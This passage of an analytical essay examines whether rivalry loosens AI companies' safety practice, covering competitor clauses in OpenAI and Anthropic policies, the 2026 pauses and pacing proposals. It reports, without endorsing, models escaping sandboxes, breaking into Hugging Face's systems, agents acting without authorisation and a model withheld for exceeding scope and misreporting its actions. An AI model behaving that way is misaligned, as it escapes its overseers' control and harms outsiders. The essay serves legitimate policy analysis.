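However, von Thun thinks that many of the companies' views about safety are "very genuinely held", and Loke believes that the companies have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". A company's view about safety can also be true even if the company benefits from it.

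Suppose a company with nothing to gain would warn of a danger 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not, a likelihood ratio of 9. A company that profits from the warning might give it 90 percent of the time in either case, a ratio of 1. The second company's motive makes its warning uninformative. The warning would be evidence against the danger only if the company were more likely to give it when there was no danger.

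Testimony is more useful when it goes against the speaker's interests. Commercial interest is enough to explain why a company would ask for limits on Chinese models. It is a much poorer explanation for supporting a rule that would delay the company's own next model while smaller rivals caught up, so in that case the company more likely means what it says.

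## Where AI companies have loosened their safety practice

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an AI company skipped a test, but they can compare each version of its published safety rules with the previous one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their rules so that some of their commitments depend on what their rivals do. These changes are the most direct public evidence that competition loosens safety practice, but a company can weaken a commitment and still do what it used to promise, or test less without changing its rules.

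### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before OpenAI releases a model with a "High" level of such a capability, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In April 2025 it added an exception. If another developer develops or releases a model this dangerous without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

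- the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly;
- its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to back this up.

OpenAI justifies this exception by saying that a careless rival could raise the risk to the whole world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Competition is the obvious explanation for the exception, since only a rival's behaviour can trigger it. The exception allows OpenAI to loosen its safeguards, but that doesn't mean it has done so. OpenAI would have to announce that it was using the exception, and the changes to its safeguards that it announced in 2026 mostly made them stricter.

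Rivals can also affect an ordinary launch. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The three conditions for lowering the required level of safeguards don't apply to this judgement, so a rival's weak safeguards could make a launch look more acceptable without OpenAI announcing anything.

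OpenAI loosened another rule in the same edition and gave a reason unrelated to rivals. It stopped tracking persuasion as a capability, which made testing for disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. A decision to concentrate on the worst disasters would explain this change even if OpenAI had no competitors.

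The law has since brought back part of that rule. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, covers harmful manipulation again, although OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. Under this second framework, OpenAI must reduce any remaining risk that is above an acceptable level before it releases a model, even if rivals are careless. Both frameworks are in force, so a rival's carelessness could let OpenAI relax its own standard but not its legal duties.

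### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its original policy of September 2023, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if development outran the company's safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call this update the policy's most significant yet.

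Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 edition) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. For models that could help a well-funded team create new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones and apply them to more uses. It recommends that the industry go further and make theft or misuse difficult even for well-resourced attackers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

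What Anthropic knows about its competitors now determines whether it must delay a model. The first three rows of the table summarise its commitments, and the last row shows the case they don't cover.

| What Anthropic knows | What it has committed to do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
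| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| It has no clear lead, and some competitors' safety is weak or unknown | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

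The last row describes the usual situation in this industry. Leads are short, and companies keep much of their safety work private. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which row applies.

The two commitments to delay also cover only "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or whose use in research has at least doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic may be near this threshold. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the estimate was uncertain and the threshold has further conditions. In July 2026, Anthropic revised the definition so that the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic says the threshold has been hard to define, which is believable, but it is awkward for a company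 to adjust a limit it may soon reach.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic describes the February change as a response to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. But Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen". If its explanation is true, Anthropic weakened a promise because it expected to lose ground, before any careless rival had overtaken it.

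Anthropic may also have doubted that it could keep the promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, a summary on a third-party website, quotes the company as saying that confidently ruling out one dangerous level of research ability "is becoming difficult". The old policy would have required Anthropic to pause if it reached a threshold without adequate safeguards. Even a company with no rivals would dislike a pause because it would delay revenue, but a company with rivals could also lose customers and market position. Rising capability and competition could both have contributed to the policy change, and nothing published shows how much each mattered.

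Politics is a third possible explanation, because the change came during a dispute with the Trump administration. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department then cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. The dispute may have made Anthropic more worried about its position, but the company was still willing to lose business over a principle.

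The aftermath supports both sides of the argument about restraint. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, so Anthropic's refusal partly changed who did the work. But Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts, so holding back seems to have won it some customers.

Anthropic's change log lists eight updates since its original policy, some of them stricter, and the company cites what competitors might do as a reason for only one of them, the February 2026 rewrite. In October 2024, it allowed six months of improvements to a model between full evaluations instead of three, saying that frequent testing left its staff too little time to develop better tests. In May 2025, it narrowed a security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, because it thought the relevant dangers did not depend much on them. Counting every loosened rule as an effect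 of the race would ignore these stated reasons, although a company may have reasons it doesn't publish.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. The *Wall Street Journal* blamed competitive pressure, an account he considers oversimplified but not wrong. The promise is clearly weaker, but that doesn't show that Anthropic released any model in 2026 that it would have held back under the old rules. Anthropic kept its existing protections as a minimum, and in April it added a statement that it might pause even in situations its list of commitments doesn't cover.

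### Two companies out of how many?

OpenAI and Anthropic both have such clauses. They account for at least 17 percent of the developers on METR's list of published safety policies (two of twelve) and at least 40 percent of the largest frontier developers (two of five). If Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) all had similar clauses, the share of the five largest would be 100 percent.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a competitor clause. If the clause must let a company lower its safeguards because of a rival, OpenAI's exception qualifies, but Anthropic's current commitments don't, because they only set out when it will delay or do more. If any safety commitment that depends on rivals counts, both companies qualify. The minimum is therefore one or two out of twelve.

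A count also needs a date, because METR's list gives editions of the Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta policies that the companies have since replaced. The Anthropic edition is from before February 2026, so a researcher who relied on it would miss the change that matters most here. That edition already had a competitor clause, since Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. If that warning counts, Anthropic's promises depended on its rivals from the start, and the 2026 rewrite made this more explicit and more central.

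Neither count measures how often companies take less care because of rivals. To estimate that, a researcher would need to know how many times a company had invoked its clause and how many times it could have.

### If a rival has already released it

The case for such clauses is sometimes called the *marginal-risk argument*, because it concerns the extra danger that one more model adds. Suppose 100 people want an AI model's help with a cyberattack, and OpenAI's safeguards would stop 95 of them. If no other model is good enough, the safeguards prevent 95 attempts. But if a rival offers an equally capable model without safeguards, 90 of those 95 people might use that one. OpenAI's safeguards would then prevent only five attempts, while still using as much computing power and refusing as many harmless requests.

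This argument is good when the danger comes from people who can switch between models, but much weaker when it comes from the model itself. Suppose two companies each run a model with an independent 5 percent chance of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident is about 9.8 percent, and if one company eliminates its risk, that falls to 5 percent. The other company's carelessness hardly reduces the benefit. OpenAI requires safeguards against both misuse and models that act against their developers' intentions, but its exception doesn't distinguish between the two.

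Anthropic's reasoning is different because it would apply even if users couldn't switch to a competitor. It fears that if a careful company pauses, it will fall behind and have less influence over how the technology develops. The strength of this argument depends on how much a pause would set the company back and whether other companies would pause too, and the race models differ on these points.

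The main objection is that one company's exception can trigger the next. Suppose five companies, including OpenAI, each block 95 percent of dangerous requests, and a sixth releases an equally capable model that blocks only 40 percent. If OpenAI's third condition were the only one, OpenAI could cut its rate to 41 percent, and so could the other four if they had the same rule. None could go below 40 percent unless the sixth company did so first, so the rule prevents an endless decline, but it still lets five companies weaken their safeguards almost to the level of one careless competitor.

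OpenAI's first condition should prevent such a large cut, because it rules out any meaningful increase in overall risk. But each company would judge its own change separately. If each change raised the overall risk by 2 percent and every company considered that too small to matter, five changes would raise it by about 10 percent. Each later company would also be measuring its change against a level of risk that the earlier ones had already raised.

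A company could also start the same chain by wrongly concluding that a rival has weaker safeguards. Companies can't easily check this, and competitors can badly misjudge rivals they can't observe, as the United States did when it overestimated the Soviet missile arsenal in the 1950s. OpenAI's requirement for rigorous confirmation helps, but OpenAI itself decides whether the evidence is good enough, and it would save money by loosening its rules.

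Safety promises that depend on what rivals do can also raise standards. If Anthropic's competitors could show that their most capable models were safe, Anthropic would have to match them or wait. This resembles the intermediate case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where racing and joint restraint are both possible. Secrecy about safety makes such promises less useful, because they work best when companies can demonstrate their precautions.

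The marginal-risk argument also assumes that a company can't change a rival's behaviour. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) proposes remedies that include joint testing and an agreement to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold. Felstead argues that fear of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may deter companies from cooperating like this even when it would benefit the public. He also cites a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI has also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a careless rival gets ahead.

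Companies could also have asked for binding rules earlier. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that they had stalled regulation for years and were therefore responsible for the race they now complain about. OpenAI has since called for shared standards so that more cautious companies aren't at a disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes, however, that the proposal doesn't settle how anyone would enforce the limits. OpenAI also says it halted some of its own training without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. If so, it didn't wait for its rivals to be equally careful before taking more care itself.

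### Shorter tests and late reports

Evidence that companies have changed what they do is harder to find than evidence that they have changed what they promise. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. Even if the reports were accurate, the shorter reviews weren't necessarily worse. If software can check in an hour what people used to check in a month, a company can save weeks without missing anything.

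OpenAI's framework from the same month partly supports this explanation. OpenAI wrote that it was releasing better models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. It attributed the faster releases to advances in *reasoning* (methods that let a model work through a problem in steps), because these improve models with less additional training. New technology could therefore explain both the faster releases and the shorter reviews. Rivals may still have influenced how quickly OpenAI turned those advances into products.

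Some tests are slow however good the software is. Experts need time to look for unexpected ways to misuse a model, and laboratory biology studies also take time. The framework requires automated tests for every covered model before release, but OpenAI carries out these slower investigations only when its advisory group wants more evidence. OpenAI also accepts that a single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A fall in total testing time therefore matters less than whether OpenAI ran the slower investigations less often, which the reports don't establish.

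OpenAI's practice did change after 2025. It planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test its Astra model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The 2025 framework had promised independent testing only if OpenAI thought a model warranted it and a suitable tester was available. But OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest risk level for cyberattacks, and extra tests for such a model don't show that ordinary launches get more testing than they did in 2025.

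A company can also test a model properly but publish the results late. Meta released its Muse Spark model on 8 April 2026 and announced its safety report the same day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The report (Meta, 2026) is dated 28 April, so either it came out 20 days after the model or this is a revised edition of an earlier report. Meta says it evaluated the model rigorously, so a late report would not mean that the tests were late. But when a report comes out after the model, outsiders can't check the company's conclusions before people start using the model.

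Some models may not get a report. OpenAI promises to publish its findings for "major deployments", and its framework covers a minor update only if the update makes the model unexpectedly more capable. OpenAI can therefore follow its own rules and still release a model it considers a minor update without a separate risk assessment. This saves effort when the update really is minor, but it also gives a company in a hurry a reason to call an update minor.

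The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Even if the newspaper was right, the staff could have continued the same work in other teams. Records of how many people assessed these risks before and after July would be more useful than knowing whether the team still exists, but they wouldn't show whether competition contributed to any change.

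### Rules that became stricter

Several of the same companies have tightened their rules while competing closely. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, concludes that the company's April 2026 policy is better than the previous one, partly because it sets a higher security standard. The analysis also finds the governance section thin and criticises the policy for relying on the company's own judgement. Meta calls its new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* "more rigorous" than the old one, though few companies would describe a new policy as less rigorous. The framework covers loss of control over AI systems as well as chemical, biological and cyber threats.

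Anthropic's rewrite removed the pledge to pause but also added duties. The company must now publish reports on the risks of its models, and it intends to have independent experts review them. It has also committed to having an outside party check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures. The new policy is weaker overall if the promise to pause was worth more than these duties. SaferAI, an organisation that grades safety policies, apparently thinks it was, since it lowered Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*. The rating assesses the policy as rewritten in February, so it is not separate evidence of less careful conduct.

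OpenAI made its largest changes after July 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It began rewriting its Preparedness Framework and strengthened its monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of certain frontier training runs before continuing them. By November, the company was training its frontier models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

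OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that these requirements slow its releases. This supports one condition of the safety claim, because it means at least some precautions trade speed for safety. But OpenAI accepted the delay while it had strong competitors, which counts against the idea that rivalry always leads to less care. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI says the changes were not solely a response to the breach but part of a wider tightening as its models grew more capable. Rivalry may still have delayed the changes, and OpenAI might have isolated its models before the break-in if it had been under less pressure.

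Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of any model with "Critical" cyber capabilities until it had specified safeguards that met a matching standard. It began to rewrite the framework as Astra was approaching that level. The new edition could specify the missing safeguards, as the old one required, or it could make the threshold less restrictive.

OpenAI has also given outsiders more access. On 16 November 2026, it signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether its models could secretly act against the company's intentions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

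Outside testing is reliable only if the tester is independent. Mills reports concerns about close ties between evaluators and the AI industry, and about the investors and funders they share. Testers can become lenient when they depend on the people they test, as happened at New York's emissions stations. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI offers some protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

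## What the pauses of 2026 show

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily stopped work on their best models or kept a finished one off the market, despite having strong rivals. These were *unilateral pauses*, meaning halts or delays that one developer adopts without a binding promise from its rivals. They contradict the argument, sometimes made by people in the AI industry, that competition leaves developers no choice because a company that slows down will be overtaken.

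| Measure | Dates in 2026 | What continued | What happened at the main rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release | February to June | Restricted access for some users | Rivals closed part of the gap, by Anthropic's account |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Security testing and repairs | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
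| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Work on a replacement, released on 17 November | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model | November to January, or longer | Releases of finished models | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to build its successors | Announced 30 November | Research with older models, and safety research with new ones | OpenAI called for shared limits the same day |

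OpenAI had also paused some frontier training in August, and Anthropic halted some of its training environments that month. Google restricted early access to its Gemini 4 Argon model, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. Restricting access is a weaker restraint than pausing training, because a company's own researchers can still use the model to build the next one.

### What the companies gave up

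OpenAI's September pause came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments, and repaired the flaws they found. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company restarted training and internal use of its frontier models 11 days after the pause began.

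OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but hasn't put a figure on it. If the pause delayed a new model by 11 days and rivals kept to their schedules, that model would lose about 22 percent of a typical seven-week lead, or none of it if engineers later made up the time.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was a different kind of sacrifice, because OpenAI had a commercial reason to do it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. A model that exceeds its instructions could harm outsiders, but it would also annoy the businesses that pay for it. The replacement arrived nearly two months later, which shows that OpenAI was willing to leave a gap in its releases. The delay is weaker evidence that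 OpenAI would accept a loss to protect people who aren't its customers.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of that, because the company says no incident caused it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced the delay on 30 November, along with proposals for a new law. Anthropic had put off *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's two main reasons. Anthropic wanted more time to improve the model's *alignment*, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and to protect its *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

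As part of the delay, Anthropic moved over 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to work such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* adds that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of others. The number of security issues means little unless we know how serious they were. Moving the staff was probably the bigger sacrifice, since they could otherwise have worked on the next model.

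Tech Trenches, which doubts that outsiders can check the delay, also objects that revenue-generating products kept coming out. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably produce a whistleblower. A training schedule from before the decision would help settle the question, and the independent evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to see one.

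The largest setback that either company has described came from withholding Mythos. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic accepted a setback that lasted much longer than OpenAI's 11 days. But he was judging his own company's decision months afterwards, and nobody knows how rivals would have done if Anthropic had released the model in February.

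### Whether rivals waited

The releases in the table give no sign that either company waited for the other. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI stopped training, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 while Anthropic was delaying its next model. The launches also don't show that either company sped up, because the companies had done most of the work earlier. To find out, a researcher would need to know whether a company changed its training plans after learning that its rival had paused.

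In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Altman soon said that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices. If he is right, competition for staff can improve safety, even while the need to win customers encourages speed.

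However, letting evaluators in takes much less time than delaying a model. The access has also fallen short of what was promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz attributes this partly to the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property. OpenAI's own pauses followed problems with its own models, so they aren't evidence that it was matching Anthropic's restraint. Gan's model of the race suggests that one company's restraint achieves little if the others continue.

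### Calls to slow down together

*Pacing* means deliberately developing AI capabilities more slowly than resources allow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed it in September as an alternative to halting development. Companies would continue to train models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He set out three steps:

- evaluators would work inside each frontier company;
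- companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress;
- democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second requires other companies to take part, and Amodei noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about deception or loss of control from models that weak. He believed that by 2026 an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. A coordinated slowdown would provide that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a company slowing down alone would lose some.

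Many people at rival companies agreed, at least in public. By July, 1,134 employees at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, and President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins".

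The employees' letter is more informative than the executives' statements, because employees who want a slower pace may be arguing against their employers' plans. But the number who signed doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagreed. Executives risk little by endorsing a joint slowdown while nobody is imposing one. ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* mentions a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models after calling for slower development. The companies' support for slower development therefore isn't evidence that they slowed down, though the releases don't make them hypocrites, since pacing allows releases.

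In September, the administration and leading AI companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for audits, as Amodei had wanted, but sets no limit on the speed of development. Audits can show whether a company follows its safety rules, but a company could pass every one and still develop new models as fast as it liked.

In his second essay, Amodei therefore asked for legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build better ones. The pacing requirement would block the training or release of models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety had improved too. He still opposes a full pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful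 AI first, that its benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on the abilities of *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

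OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while a better model might give it one in five, for a perplexity of 5. OpenAI has begun to publish its own scores. If other companies did the same, restraint could become easier, since hidden progress makes it harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be or how to enforce it. Amodei's waiting period would be easier to enforce, because it is a number of days.

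Both proposals assume that caution puts a company at a disadvantage when it acts alone. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) notes that OpenAI also wants many companies to succeed instead of one winning the race. An agreement that achieved this would reduce the prize for coming first, and most of the race models predict that companies hurry less when the prize is smaller.

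### Other reasons to stop

Concern for safety is only one possible reason for these pauses. The companies may have feared lawsuits, needed to repair their systems, wanted to impress investors, or hoped for rules that would hurt smaller competitors.

Fear of lawsuits is a more plausible motive for OpenAI than for Anthropic. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that had suffered damage might sue. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that complying with a new AI law should not protect a company from claims for harm it carelessly causes. A company that slowed down mainly because it feared such claims would be more likely to ask for protection from them. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a company that considers itself more careful than its rivals could gain from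 a law that punishes carelessness.

The need for repairs explains much of OpenAI's September pause. A company without competitors would also stop to fix a system that its own models could escape from. Competition might still have made the pause shorter than it should have been. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The 11-day pause may have been long enough, or OpenAI may have restarted before finding every serious flaw.

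Repairs explain Anthropic's delay less well if Amodei is right that no incident prompted it. But he wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face breach had been its own, so Anthropic could have been responding to an incident at its rival.

The share sale is harder to rule out as a motive. Alberto mentions the view that Amodei's September essay was marketing for Anthropic's flotation. The company released two new models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November, as one would expect if it wanted to look both responsible and commercially strong. But it had already disclosed the pretraining delay in its prospectus as a risk to investors. Amodei's 30 November essay about the delay came too late to help with the sale, which had already raised $81 billion. It could still have helped the share price, which matters to staff and investors who own shares.

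The share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches concludes that investors didn't regard the six-week delay as a cost, but notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day. Investors could also have read about the delay in October, so its cost may already have been in the price. The rise is therefore almost useless as evidence of whether the delay was expensive.

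Some of Amodei's proposals, such as audits and risk assessments, could plausibly be intended to burden smaller rivals, and a joint slowdown would help the current leaders stay ahead. But the waiting period would most hurt companies whose own models speed up their research. METR thinks AI caused most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, so Anthropic would probably be among the companies hurt most. Amodei also wants a federal law to let states pass stricter ones, whereas a company seeking light and predictable rules would usually want a single national standard.

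Developers had a choice under any of these explanations. If OpenAI stopped because it feared lawsuits, for example, competition was still too weak to keep it going. Which explanation is right matters more for predicting what happens next. If companies pause only after something goes wrong, nobody should expect a pause to prevent the first serious accident.

### How much pressure remains

The pauses also don't disprove the speed claim or the safety claim, because both compare what a company does with what it would have done without rivals. Suppose Anthropic delayed its model by six weeks but would have delayed it by six months if no other company had been close. Competition would have shortened the pause by four and a half months.

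Anthropic's waiting period offers a rare chance to make that comparison. Amodei recommends that every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic, acting alone, has adopted only 14. Global News attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the need to keep up with rivals. That is reasonable, but Amodei calls the shorter period an experiment and says Anthropic may extend it, so the company might have started with 14 days even without competitors. Until Congress acts, Amodei can also recommend 90 days without giving anything up. If Anthropic adopted the longer period as soon as its rivals had to, competition would be a much stronger explanation for the gap.

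Even the longer wait might not delay superintelligence by much. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested waits of two lengths in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days, or about four months, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. The delays were this short because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. The result depends on the forecasting model's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. It also doesn't measure the other benefits of waiting, such as having two weeks to notice that a new AI model is dangerous before giving it important work.

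The length of a pause may depend on how far ahead a company is. Anthropic withheld Mythos for about four months when, by Amodei's account, it was several months ahead. Its later delay, in starting to train a model, was planned to last at least six weeks, in a market where he says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This fits what Armstrong and colleagues predict, that a leader takes more risk as its lead shrinks. But there are only two cases, and withholding a finished model is different from delaying training.

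One commenter on StanislavKrym's post said Anthropic refused to stop for longer because a company that thinks its AI is safer than its rival's won't want to let the rival go first. Tan explains early deployment in much the same way. A short delay is less risky because the company can probably stay ahead. But several companies could each believe they are the safest.

The evidence from 2026 supports only the conclusion that companies can resist competitive pressure for weeks or months. The longest halt to training in the table was due to last from November to January, and the longest hold on a finished model lasted about four months. No frontier developer has yet shown that it would stop for a year while its rivals continued, or that it would accept losing the lead permanently.

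The companies' requests for binding rules are further evidence of competitive pressure, because a developer that could slow down without being put at a disadvantage would have less need for a law that also slowed its competitors. But a developer protecting its market position might ask for the same law, so the details of a request are better evidence. A company's support for a 90-day wait that would delay its own research more than its rivals' would be stronger evidence than its support for an audit it could easily afford.

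## Whether the United States and China are in an arms race

People who say that American companies can't slow down for long usually cite China. If both governments are building up AI as fast as they can while watching each other, an American slowdown could let China take the lead. If China isn't racing, or keeps up only by copying American models, the United States would lose less by slowing down.

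Two tests follow from the definition of an arms race: whether the build-up is unusually fast, and whether each government builds more because of the other. A third test is whether both governments want the same thing. The two countries may watch each other closely even if only one wants to be first to AGI and the other wants robots in its factories.

### Richardson's equations

In the 1930s, the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson worked out what happens when two countries react to each other's weapons. If *x* is one country's level of arms and *y* is the other's, they change at these rates:

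change in *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

change in *y* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The *reactions*, *k* and *l*, measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The *costs*, *a* and *b*, measure how strongly the burden of each country's own arms holds it back from arming further. The *grievances*, *g* and *h*, are each country's reasons to arm that don't depend on how many arms its rival has.

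Suppose cost and grievance are 1 on both sides and each reaction is 0.5. Both countries start with nothing and build until they reach a level of 2, where each country's reaction adds 1, its grievance adds 1 and its costs take away 2. If each reaction is 1.2 instead, they never stop. At a level of 2, reaction and grievance add 3.4 against costs of 2, and at a level of 10 they add 13 against costs of 10. With grievances on both sides, the build-up has a limit only if the product of the two reactions is smaller than the product of the two costs. A country with a reaction of 1.2 facing one with a reaction of 0.5 would therefore settle at 5.5, and the other would settle at 3.75.

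If neither country reacted to the other, each would still settle at 1 because of its grievance. So when both have a reaction of 0.5 and settle at 2, rivalry accounts for half of their arms. Someone who saw only the arms couldn't tell how much came from rivalry, because a country with a grievance of 2 and no reaction would also settle at 2. For AI, the grievance term has to include the hope of profit and economic growth, which could produce an enormous build-up even if the two countries ignored each other.

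### Is the build-up unusually fast?

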